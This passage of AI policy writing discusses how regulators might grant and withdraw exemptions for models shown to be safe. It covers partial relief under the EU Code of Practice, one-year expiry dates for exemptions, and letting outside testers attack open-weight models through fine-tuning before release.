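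The EU code allows partial relief through its terms for similarly safe models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra to do for them. But if a later attack undermined the evidence for Opus, the company would have to reconsider the lighter terms for Sonnet and Haiku on the same day.

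An expiry date would do the most to reduce developers' incentive to avoid testing. SB 1047's June text, the EU guidelines and the select agent regulation set no expiry date for their exemptions or exclusions. If an AI exemption lasted only a year, a developer would have to produce new evidence to keep it. The regulator would need enough staff to review renewals on time. Otherwise it would either let safe models' exemptions lapse or extend exemptions without checking the evidence. Because a capability can return well before the year is over, the rules would also need a way to restore full duties earlier.

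These remedies do little for weights that are already public, so an open-weight developer has to use them before release. For example, the developer could host the model for several months while outside testers attack it with fine-tuning and supplied documents. If the capability returns during that time, the developer can still withdraw the model.
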